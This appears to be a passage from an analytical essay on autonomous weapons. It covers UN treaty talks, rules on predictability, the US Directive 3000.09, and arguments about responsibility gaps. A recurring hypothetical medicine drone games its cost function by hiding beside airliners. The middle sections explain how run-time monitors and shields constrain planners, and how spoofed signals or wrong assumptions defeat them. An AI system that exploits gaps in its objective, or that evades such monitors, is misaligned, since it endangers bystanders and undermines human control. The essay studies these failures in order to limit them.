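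They did not succeed. Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" and that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible. For now, the prohibition based on effects is a clause in an expert report and creates no new legal obligation.

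### Whether existing law is enough

According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that international humanitarian law (IHL) already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that he saw no "convincing arguments" for further prohibitions. He added that states should decide for themselves how to keep such weapons under human control. The United States has put more weight on the possible benefits. Its 2020 statement to the experts, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, describes using the technology for humanitarian and security purposes as one of the main challenges, and cites an agreed principle that it can help armies comply with IHL. During the final week of talks in 2026, the American delegate mostly wanted the text to state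 existing law accurately.

The two sides are closer on paragraph 32 than this suggests. The UN General Assembly has reaffirmed that states must not use any weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. Paragraph 32 refers to what IHL already requires, so it prohibits little or nothing that was previously legal. The ICRC more or less concedes this by proposing additions so that the text "does not merely restate the provisions of IHL". The two sides mainly disagree about whether a specific written rule would change what armies do.

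One reason for a new treaty is that states disagree about what existing law requires of them. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the report applies to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the clauses reflect customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. The United States has not ratified the Protocol either. "Existing law is enough" therefore means different things to different states, and Austria warned at the September meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". A new treaty would set a single wording, but only for states that joined it, and a state that has stayed out of the Protocol for decades may well stay out of the treaty too.

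Human Rights Watch cites as precedents the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the Convention so that no single government could block them. Both treaties prohibited weapons that IHL already covered in general terms. The precedent is mixed, because the United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty. States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons face the same choice, since the main producers could block one negotiated within the Convention or decline to join one negotiated outside it.

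The ICRC's proposed additions would go well beyond existing law. They would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of a person, and allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out attacks on objects such as a bus, which is a military objective only while soldiers use it. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon triggered by people would not pose a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons. A flat prohibition avoids many of the problems of prediction because a commander would not have to estimate anything. However, it would also prohibit a weapon that could recognise surrender perfectly,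 if anyone ever built one.

If some autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives, prohibiting them could lead to more civilian deaths. Supporters of the rule against unpredictable effects have a good reply to this objection. An army can claim the benefit only if it has evidence of how the weapon performs in the conditions where it will be used. Much of that evidence would also help show that people can anticipate the weapon's effects, in which case the rule might not prohibit it. The reply does not work for the flat prohibition on targeting people, which would apply regardless of the evidence.

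### A weapon's actions and its effects

A hypothetical weapon hunts warships in a stretch of sea where the navy has confirmed there are no civilian vessels. Its planner is so complicated that nobody can predict which ship it will attack or from which direction, but it will hit either a warship or nothing. A second weapon follows one written rule, to fire at any vehicle over ten tonnes on a certain road. Its response to such a vehicle is predictable, but nobody knows whether the next one will be a tank or a coach full of schoolchildren. A rule against weapons with unpredictable effects would allow the first weapon and prohibit the second, while a rule that required only a predictable machine would do the opposite.

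The rule about effects gives the better answer in both cases, and it fits the legal argument because Articles 51 and 57 address harm to civilians. But a weapon's effects depend on how it works. The weapon at sea is acceptable only if its software keeps it inside the area, and a commander has to know this before launch. The loss of the four terms matters because, when predictability is not explicitly required, a government can more easily claim to anticipate a weapon's effects without showing that it knows how the software will behave. The report still refers to legal reviews of new weapons, which might expose an unsupported claim, but governments usually conduct these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

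The words "in attack" leave another gap. Suppose an armed version of the medicine drone flies beside an airliner on the way to its target, and gunners aiming at the drone hit the airliner. The passengers die because of the drone's route, not its attack, so paragraph 32 may not apply if it kept this phrase. Article 57 separately requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which probably covers the route, but only in very general terms.

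The clause on mission parameters would not help much either. If these parameters are the limits on targets, area, duration and number of engagements, the drone can learn to fly beside airliners without changing any of them. Türkiye stated its understanding that the corresponding clause in the 2026 text allows a system to act by itself within parameters a person has authorised, including for "self-protection and navigation". Flying beside an airliner to avoid gunfire would fit both terms. The wording seems to apply to machines that rewrite their orders, not to a drone that follows its orders in a way nobody expected.

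### How much unpredictability is too much

No weapon is perfectly predictable. Gunners cannot predict exactly where the next shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter at a given range, so they can keep their fire away from a school. None of the UN texts sets a number for how much uncertainty is acceptable. The December draft refers to whatever IHL requires in the circumstances, and the ICRC's working paper describes functions that are "adequately" predictable and reliable. This wording lets lawyers adapt the rule to a desert or a city, but two honest commanders could reach different conclusions about the same weapon.

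The rule is easier to apply if it distinguishes known risks from unknown ones. A commander who knows that one in every hundred shots from a gun goes astray can weigh that risk and decide whether to use it. This is impossible with an autonomous weapon if nobody knows whether it goes astray once in a thousand missions or once in five. The argument for prohibition applies most clearly to weapons of this kind. On this reading, the law would require an upper limit on the harm that the weapon could plausibly do, supported by evidence from similar conditions, but would not require a commander to predict each action.

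A ceiling on the risk of a single launch is not enough. Suppose a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking something outside its authorised targets. An officer might reasonably accept that risk for one launch, but an army that launches 2,000 of these weapons should expect about two such attacks, and has an 86% chance of at least one if the failures are independent. Identical software makes a shared fault likely, which could cause many of the weapons to go wrong on the same day. The December draft's limit on the number of engagements addresses part of this problem, but it applies to each system separately and does not limit how many systems an army launches.

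A commander could often meet this standard by restricting the weapon to a smaller area or a shorter time. In those cases, a prohibition based on effects would have much the same result as the strict limits and testing that some governments prefer to a ban. The results would differ when no practical limit could keep the possible harm below a known maximum, as in a crowded city where enemy fighters move among civilians. The prohibition would then require the commander to attack by other means or not attack.

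## The case for limiting and testing such systems

Those who would allow autonomous weapons agree that a commander must know what a weapon might do, but deny that the commander must know each action in advance. An officer who sends out a patrol does not know which ditch it will shelter in. The officer tells the soldiers where to go, when to come back and whom they may shoot, and relies on their training for the rest. Supporters would treat a machine much the same way, by testing it, setting limits and letting it choose within them.

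### Predicting the range of actions

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft described an autonomous aircraft as one whose overall activity would be predictable even though its individual actions might not be. The definition referred to a future machine, and the British government said at the time that it had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, the British standard since 2024 has been "appropriate human oversight".

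"Overall activity" could mean the average result or the whole range of results. Predicting the average is not enough, because a weapon that usually harms nobody may occasionally kill 30 people. The argument for using a weapon is much stronger if the commander can predict the range and therefore knows the worst plausible outcome before launch.

Unpredictability can help if it stays within a known range. Suppose a supply drone can reach an outpost through either of two valleys, and the enemy has enough gunners to cover only one. If the drone always takes the shorter valley, the gunners will wait there. If it picks a valley at random, it gets through at least half the time wherever they wait. The commander does not know which valley it will take, but has checked that nobody lives in either. An army can surprise its enemy this way without being dangerously surprised itself, as long as its commander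 knows the limits on what the drone can do and the enemy does not. Gunners who watch enough flights will work out those limits, so the commander has to keep changing them.

A machine's unexpected choice can also be better than a person's. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo won a game against the champion Lee Sedol after playing a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. A drone might likewise find a route that is safer for everyone and that no officer would have considered. But the rules of Go settle who has won, so AlphaGo could not win by harming something its programmers forgot to count. A drone's cost function can leave out such a harm, so a route can score very well and still be dangerous, as when the drone flew beside an airliner.

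### The comparison with soldiers

Soldiers are unpredictable too. The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary person who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well and controls anger and fear. Psychologists have found for decades that bias, emotion and physical limits distort people's decisions, and Heller thinks this is especially true in combat. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with international humanitarian law better than human soldiers ever have. He proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification", in which the main human check takes place before the weapon is used.

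Heller is right that critics should compare the machine with real soldiers. If frightened conscripts at a checkpoint shoot at one harmless car in 200, a machine that shoots at one in 1,000 would save lives, even if nobody could predict which car. But evidence that soldiers make many mistakes does not show that any particular machine makes fewer. Heller's claim that the better machine is "only a matter of time" is a forecast about sensors and software, and an army deciding what to use this year needs test results for the machine it has.

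Human mistakes are also more familiar. Officers rotate soldiers because they know that tired ones misjudge things. A machine may fail in ways that no soldier would. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned members of the US Congress in testimony that statistical AI can produce substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in its inputs. Officers have no similar sense of which change in the light will confuse a target recogniser.

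### The American rules

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known official attempt to put this position into practice. It requires designers to build weapons that leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. This judgment can include deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

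The directive requires realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must stop attacking or ask an operator before continuing. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the technology must be transparent to and auditable by the relevant personnel.

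Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. Some systems are exempt, such as human-supervised guns that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for urgent military need, as the trade publication Breaking Defense noted when the current version of the policy came out.

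A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that they fall outside what the officials approved. This rule would cover a new software version with a different cost function. It might not cover the drone that gradually learned that flying beside airliners was safe for drones, because its algorithm and mission stayed the same and only an estimate changed. Under the directive, the armed services must also monitor weapons for changes in design or surroundings that call for more testing. This monitoring might reveal the drone's new behaviour if it included the routes flown.

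The Pentagon may not monitor such systems after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps teach staff its guidelines on responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The survey suggests that monitoring is one of the weaker parts of the system, but it does not show that the Pentagon has broken the directive, because it covered several kinds of AI project, some at an early stage.

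The directive also has gaps in coverage. It excludes unarmed vehicles, so it would not apply to the medicine drone. Even for an armed drone, it mainly addresses the "unintended engagement". The 2012 version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines this as a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend as targets. Like the words "in attack" in the UN draft, this definition would not cover an airliner that gunners hit while aiming at the drone.

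The 2023 directive may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid revision might shorten testing or reduce human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and on 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the rule. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would make the phrase about human judgement more specific by requiring a way to stop the weapon, fail-safes that allow manual control, and records of how it selected its targets.

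### Fixing surprises one at a time

The medicine drone shows why the type of limit matters. Its planner ranks option D, flying beside an airliner, as best, with an expected cost of 1. When the programmers find out, they forbid flight near airliners. The planner then picks the remaining option with the lowest expected cost, which is B, flying over the busy road, at 3.

Suppose they then forbid flight over roads. Waiting has a penalty of 5, so the drone will now wait unless it finds a route with a lower penalty. A planner that searches the whole map may find such a route low over a school, where gunners usually hold fire and the chance of losing the drone is 4%. That route has a penalty of 4, so the drone takes it. Each ban is sensible and works as intended, but it removes one option without changing the scoring that favoured it. Danger to bystanders still adds little or nothing to a route's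 penalty, so the next-best route is quite likely to endanger somebody else.

A commander could instead confine the drone for two hours to a strip of farmland that soldiers have checked. The strip contains the launch site and route A, which passes the guns. This rules out the airliner, the road and the school, along with every other route outside the strip, including those nobody has thought of. The drone can fly past the guns at an expected cost of 10 or wait at a cost of 5, so it waits. If the guns withdraw and the chance of losing the drone falls below 5%, it flies. Otherwise the two hours run out and, because of the limit, the clinic gets no medicine that day.

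The time limit matters because the commander's knowledge goes out of date. If there is a 1% chance each hour that people move into the strip, the chance is 2% over two hours and 21% over a day. Limiting the drone's battery also roughly limits the area it can reach if its navigation fails. At 30 metres per second in still air, a drone with ten minutes of power can travel at most 18 kilometres.

Limits on area and time cap much of the possible harm without requiring anyone to imagine each way it could happen, but the cap is only as reliable as the commander's knowledge of the area. The limits do not correct the cost function, so the drone would still fly over a farmhouse inside the strip that the soldiers had overlooked. They also do not contain every effect of the flight, since shells that miss the drone may land far outside the strip.

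### How a monitor enforces a limit

A planner may contain too much code, or too many learned numbers, for engineers to prove that it will always keep the drone inside the strip. Run-time assurance avoids the need for such a proof. Engineers add a much simpler program, called a monitor, which tracks the drone and takes over from the planner when the drone is about to break a limit. They have to verify only the monitor, the switch that transfers control and the fallback manoeuvre, however complicated the planner is.

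A monitor could keep the drone inside the strip by measuring the distance to the boundary ahead once a second. Each time, it would check whether the drone could still turn away in time in the worst case, where the planner steers it straight at the boundary. The monitor would not examine the planned route or the reasons for it.

The engineers work out the necessary distance in advance. The drone flies at 30 metres per second. Up to a second may pass before the next check, and the controls take another second to respond, so the drone may cover 60 metres before it starts to turn. The turn takes it another 100 metres forward, and its measured position may be off by 20 metres, which brings the total to 180 metres. If a check shows 180 metres or less, the monitor disconnects the planner and starts the turn.

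The fallback is a fixed routine in which the drone turns back, flies to a point over an empty field and circles there until the planner produces a route that stays inside, or until the battery runs low and it lands. The engineers must choose a fallback that is safe whenever the monitor might trigger it, which is often the hardest part. Circling is a poor choice within range of the guns. For a weapon, the natural fallback is to hold fire, though this may be dangerous for a ship under missile attack.

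The US Air Force has had a monitor of this general kind on its F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the complex controller it overrides. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

Proofs about a monitor depend on their assumptions. Suppose the engineers assumed still air, but a wind of 10 metres per second is blowing the drone towards the boundary. The drone covers 80 metres instead of 60 before turning and drifts about another 50 during the turn, so it could end up roughly 70 metres outside the boundary even though every part of the monitor has worked correctly. The engineers can allow for wind by making the monitor intervene earlier, but this leaves the planner less room, and in a narrow strip the drone might spend most of its time turning round.

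Enemies can attack the monitor as well. If it uses the same satellite receiver as the planner, a false signal misleads both. Gunners who learn that the drones must keep away from airliners could broadcast false airliner signals around the clinic, and no drone would approach it. Anyone who discovers a fixed limit can predict its effects, which partly removes the advantage of surprise.

### Learning within limits

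Reinforcement learning needs further safeguards, because a system that learns by trial and error in the real world could make an error that causes a disaster. Engineers can use a method called shielding to restrict the system to permitted actions. Before the system chooses, the shield removes any action that could lead to a forbidden situation, and the system learns by trying the actions that remain.

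The shield must check more than one step ahead. For example, a narrow valley might end at a village the drone must not fly over. Entering the valley breaks no rule, but the drone has no room to turn round inside, so it will reach the village. To find such traps, engineers draw up a simplified model of the situations the drone can be in and mark the forbidden ones. They then mark every situation in which each available action might lead to a marked one, and repeat this until there is nothing left to mark. The shield allows only actions that cannot lead to a marked situation, so it stops the drone from entering the valley.

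A shield around airliners would have held however low the drone estimated the risk of flying near them. But as with any ban, the engineers would have had to think of airliners in advance, and the guarantee depends on how accurate their simplified model is. They also need to keep the shield in place after training, because a drone that could never enter the valley has had no chance to learn to stay out of it.

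Monitors and shields work best with things that are easy to measure, such as position, height, time and the number of shots fired. Nobody knows how to write a short program that decides whether a man in a doorway is a fighter and can be proven correct. A monitor for that task would need recognition software like the weapon's own and would be just as hard to verify. The engineering case for using these weapons is therefore strongest where keeping them inside an area is enough to protect civilians, such as on the open sea, and much weaker in a town.

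### Damage before anyone can intervene

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raises a different worry. He assumes for the sake of argument that an autonomous weapon works properly and lawfully under most conditions, then asks how much damage it could do if it went wrong before a person could correct it. This "damage potential" depends on the weapon's task, its surroundings, how fast it operates, and how long the failure lasts before it is corrected.

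Suppose an autonomous gun starts to mistake tractors for tanks. It fires every ten seconds, and its supervisor needs two minutes to notice the problem and stop it, so it fires about 12 times. Fifty guns with the same software in similar fields would fire about 600 times. If a person had to approve each shot, an alert operator could refuse the first one. Scharre describes this person as a natural fail-safe. He warns that, in the most extreme case, a weapon with nobody to stop it could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

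Identical machines can all fail at once, which weakens Heller's comparison with soldiers. Suppose that on a given day 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of attacking the wrong target, and 100 identical machines have a 1% chance of meeting conditions that make them all do so. Each group averages one wrong attack a day. The chance of ten or more wrong attacks in a day is less than one in ten million for the soldiers, but the machines have a 1% chance of making 100. Real soldiers are not fully independent, since they share orders, rumours and bad intelligence. Even so, comparing only the averages would miss the main difference between the two groups.

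Another difference is that Heller compares the machine with a soldier, while Scharre compares it with a similar machine that needs a person's approval for each attack. An autonomous weapon could well be safer than a soldier but more dangerous than the same weapon with an operator. Scharre prefers to combine people and machines whenever possible, which would keep much of the machine's precision.

Supporters of using such systems reply that limits can reduce the damage potential directly. If operators load each gun with two rounds and switch on only ten guns at a time, a shared fault can produce at most 20 wrong shots before someone checks the results. Scharre himself accepts that the risks of extremely simple weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled settings. He doubts that this extends to complex weapons, whose operators may not know what conditions will make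 them fail. A cap on ammunition still limits the damage in those cases, whatever causes the failure.

They can also question how well the human fail-safe works. Jamming can cut the operator off, and a missile may arrive before anyone has pressed a button. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Even when operators have time, they may approve whatever the software recommends. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told the hearing covered by Military Times that an approval button "alone does not demonstrate the control". She was warning about AI in targeting, but her point also weakens the claim that approval makes a weapon safe. Even so, it is a poor reason to remove the operator, because the army could instead give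 that person more time and fewer machines to watch.

Staged deployment extends the idea of a cap to the whole fleet. An army might first let the software recommend targets without firing, then use a few weapons on a range, then a few in a remote area under supervision, and increase the numbers only when the results are good. A fault that appears early then affects only a few machines. A clean record at each stage is only statistical evidence of safety, and rare faults can easily go undetected through several stages.

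The Pentagon is planning something partly similar. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter from the leaders of Project Agincourt, which is setting up a new command for autonomous warfare. They wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military buys in larger numbers. This could reveal faults early, but it depends on how performance is judged, because the drones that hid beside airliners would win if judges counted only deliveries and lost drones.

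The new command is also meant to operate on a large scale. Its mission includes working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", and it is due to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Cheap drones are useful to an army largely because it can launch many at once. Switching on ten at a time would be one of the best protections against a shared fault, but it would give up much of that advantage, and a commander who is losing a battle will be under pressure to switch on the rest.

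## The case that no one can fairly be held responsible

Limits and tests make surprises rarer and smaller, but sooner or later a system that passed its tests and stayed inside its limits will kill someone through a choice nobody expected, and the family will ask who is to blame. Some philosophers and lawyers think that certain cases leave a "responsibility gap", in which nobody is to blame even though somebody ought to be responsible.

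A responsibility gap differs from an accident in that somebody ought to be to blame. If lightning kills a farmer, nobody is to blame and nobody needs to be. Andreas Matthias, who first set out the problem for learning machines, argues mainly that nobody is to blame for some of the things those machines do. Robert Sparrow adds a reason why somebody has to be to blame in war.

### Makers who lose control

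In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible, because it states what the machine will do and so passes control from the maker to the user. This applies even to a candle, whose manual is unwritten. A user who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

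Machines that keep learning in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to judge new ground that looks similar. One day it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sensible, the code was correct, and the rover based its decision on facts it collected after landing. The maker of a learning elevator may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually be as short as possible, but cannot predict that the elevator will leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour.

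Matthias describes this as a gradual loss of control. A traditional programmer writes every line and can find and fix every error. Someone who trains a neural network can only test it from outside. Someone who builds a system that learns by trial and error while in use has to let it make errors.

His argument comes down to this:

Premise 1: It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee and control it.

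Premise 2: A learning machine's behavior depends on what it encounters after deployment, so its makers cannot foresee or control its particular actions.

Premise 3: Its operators often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information they lack.

Conclusion: Nobody can fairly be held responsible for those actions.

Premise 2 is plausible for machines that actually learn in use. The argument depends mainly on premise 1, which is ambiguous. It could mean that people must foresee the particular action, or only that the machine will sometimes do that sort of thing. Matthias needs the first, stricter reading. In a footnote he considers a manufacturer who knows that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, and dismisses such statistics as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

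That is hard to accept. If a builder knows that one in fifty scaffolds of a certain make collapses, most people would blame him for sending workers up them, even though he cannot tell which ones will collapse. Matthias partly concedes this in another footnote, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, though it may be the main one for the family of someone killed by a machine.

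### The programmer, the officer and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has identified them correctly, but perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow notes that this "reason" might just be the result of weighing the battlefield factors its programmers told it to consider. It would then be the same kind of risk calculation that sent the medicine drone towards the airliner. A person who did the same would face war crime charges.

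Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. And if the machine learns and chooses for itself, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- The officer who launched the aircraft did not control its choice, and Sparrow thinks that punishing people for what they did not control is unfair.
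- The machine cannot be punished. An army could dock its wages or lock it up, but punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people could feel sorry about. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders do not fully control them, but who understand too little to be blamed.

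To show why it matters if nobody is responsible for a death, Sparrow adds the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He makes an exception for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. His premise would therefore seem to allow a weapon if someone could be held responsible for all but one in ten thousand of the deaths it caused.

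Sparrow's argument depends little on unpredictability. He accepts that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that people cannot always predict it, using it is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer remains responsible for shells that go astray. The officer escapes blame only if the machine is "really choosing" its own targets, and Sparrow admits that this kind of choice remains somewhat mysterious. For him, a fully autonomous agent acts on ends that it has in some sense chosen. A planner that minimises a cost function works towards ends that programmers chose, so by this standard the medicine drone is closer to artillery than to a child soldier. A trained agent that revised its own goals would be harder to classify.

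Matthias's argument therefore applies to many more machines than Sparrow's, but Sparrow better explains why a responsibility gap would be serious. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines and must adapt its laws and moral practice, whereas Sparrow thinks armies should not deploy weapons that create the gap.

### Intent and foreseeability in law

A war crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, points out that a machine could carry out the act but could not have the state of mind, so prosecutors would have to find it in a person.

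Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Awareness that it might happen is generally not enough, so recklessness usually does not qualify. An officer who believed that a weapon had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking civilians, and hoped it would not, would lack the required intent. Human Rights Watch concludes that people would be directly responsible only if they deployed the weapon intending to commit a crime. It also doubts that command responsibility, which holds superiors responsible for failing to stop their subordinates' crimes, would cover the remaining cases.

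A general who approves many thousands of such launches can be almost certain that at least one will go wrong. Courts are unlikely to treat this knowledge as intent, because by the same reasoning they would have to convict anyone who had used artillery on a large scale.

Negligence, the part of civil law that deals with carelessness, does not require intent. It usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, by the lawyer Matt Scherer (2016), explains why harm is difficult to foresee when a system learns. He imagines a weapon that learned while fighting in the Caucasus that houses with certain features often hid snipers. In a later war in Sana'a, it detects a similar house and fires a rocket, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the area could have said that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a poor place for a sniper.

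A soldier trained on one howitzer can use any other of the same model. But to foresee the attack in Sana'a, the soldier would also have needed to know what that particular machine had learned in the Caucasus, and which part of that learning would matter on a different street. Its designers could not have known what it would experience after delivery.

Foreseeability gives defendants less protection than this suggests. Scherer notes that many American states no longer use it to decide whether an action legally caused a harm, and ask instead whether the defendant created or increased the risk. Where courts do use it, they often require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a British case from 1963, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion nobody could have expected burned him badly. The workmen's employer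 was still liable, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner*, an asbestos cement cover slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The employer was not liable, because the court treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. The two cases are hard to reconcile, and the outcome of a lawsuit over a learning machine could easily depend on how broadly the judge describes the harm.

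Victims might not win a claim even if the harm was foreseeable. Human Rights Watch notes that a civilian death does not prove that a weapon was defective, since the law of war permits some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. In the United States, the military and its contractors are also largely immune from lawsuits over combat. Governments could pay victims without proof of fault, as some do for vaccine injuries, but the organisation argues that such payments would not provide accountability, because they condemn nobody and do little to deter future harm.

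### Too many contributors

In Scherer's example, American and Indian companies built the weapon together. A lieutenant general sent fifty of them to the war, a major assigned one to a platoon, and a lieutenant ordered it to strike any sniper nests it found. All three officers had given similar orders before without incident. The experience that led to the weapon's error came from a different conflict, possibly under another army. It is hard to find one person in this chain who knew enough to expect the attack and had the power to prevent it.

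Coeckelbergh (2010), in *Moral Responsibility, Technology, and Experiences of the Tragic*, makes a similar point about engineering disasters such as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Work on a complex technology is often spread across many people, each with incomplete control and knowledge. Traditional moral theories expect more of both than any of these people has.

The medicine drone could go wrong in the same way. One team chooses what the cost function includes when the drone flies only along three approved routes. Another team later lets the planner search the whole map. A data company supplies accurate records showing that gunners hold fire near airliners. Each contribution is reasonable on its own, but together they lead the drone to hide beside an airliner.

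Human Rights Watch warns that programmers and operators could each shift the blame to the other, which would make it difficult to prove who was at fault. Better records would help with this problem of evidence, but complete records of the drone's development might show only that everyone did their own job competently. Someone who believes in a responsibility gap would say that nobody is to blame in that case. A critic would ask who should have checked how the parts fitted together, and why nobody was given that job.

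Investigators may blame whoever was closest to the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such people "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Her examples include users of automated driving systems who had no say in the design. Sparrow raises the same worry about fighter pilots who rely on software to label other aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot gives the final order but has no time to check the label. Punishing the pilot for a wrong label would give the victims' relatives someone to blame, but it would be unfair and would put little pressure on the people who could improve the software. Requiring an expert to check every decision often fails too, because people build such machines for places where no expert is available, as Matthias says of an automated cancer test for remote areas.

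### Gaps that might be welcome

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but denies that people should always try to close them. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither clearly outweighs the other. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they had too few ventilators for their patients. Whoever decides will fail somebody, and may suffer guilt and public anger for a choice that had no right answer. Handing the decision to another person only moves this burden. A machine would not suffer from it, so giving the decision to a machine can spare people, but only if they do not then look for a human to blame.

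The main objection, which Danaher takes from the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, is that people who delegate a decision stay responsible for it. On this view, hospital managers who let software divide their budget are responsible if something goes wrong, because they chose to settle the matter that way. Danaher replies that delegating can be blameless even when the outcome is bad, and that in a truly tragic case nobody deserved blame in the first place. He concedes that people could avoid blame by calling ordinary decisions tragic and handing them to machines, so he wants open discussion before anyone delegates.

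His reply works reasonably well for ventilators, because the managers know which choice they are handing over, but it does not help with unforeseen calculations. Nobody knew there was a choice between patients at the clinic and passengers on an airliner, so nobody handed that choice to the medicine drone. For serious unanticipated harms, Danaher suggests paying victims from social insurance funds, which is open to Human Rights Watch's objection that compensation is not accountability.

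### What has to be true

For no one to be to blame, two conditions must hold for everyone involved. The harm must have been unforeseeable in kind, not only in detail. The decision to build and deploy the system must also have been blameless, given how much the system was needed, how well those involved had tested and limited it, and what they had told one another about its dangers. An officer who could not have imagined the harm is still at fault for skipping the tests that would have revealed it, and if even one engineer was careless, someone can fairly be held responsible.

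Most of the standard examples fail the first condition. People who send a rover to Mars know that it may fall into a hole, and armies have long fired on the wrong targets. A defender of the argument could describe the harm more narrowly, as an attack caused by applying a lesson from the Caucasus in Sana'a, where it did not hold. But almost any harm becomes unforeseeable if it is described in enough detail, even a shell hitting a particular kitchen.

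Sparrow's surrendering soldiers are a better candidate, because the harm does seem to be of a different kind. An army prepared for a weapon that sometimes fails to recognise a surrender might not be prepared for one that recognises it and fires anyway because prisoners are expensive to guard. It is less clear that the programmers would be blameless. They would have penalised the weapon for guarding prisoners but penalised it too little, or not at all, for killing them. Engineers have long known that planning algorithms exploit such omissions, and since 2007 they have also had Sparrow's example as a warning.

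## The case that people answer for the risk they accept

People who reject the responsibility gap judge someone who launches an autonomous system much as they would judge a builder who sends workers up scaffolds he knows sometimes collapse. They ask whether anyone took an unjustified risk by switching the machine on, whereas Matthias asks whether anyone could foresee its particular action.

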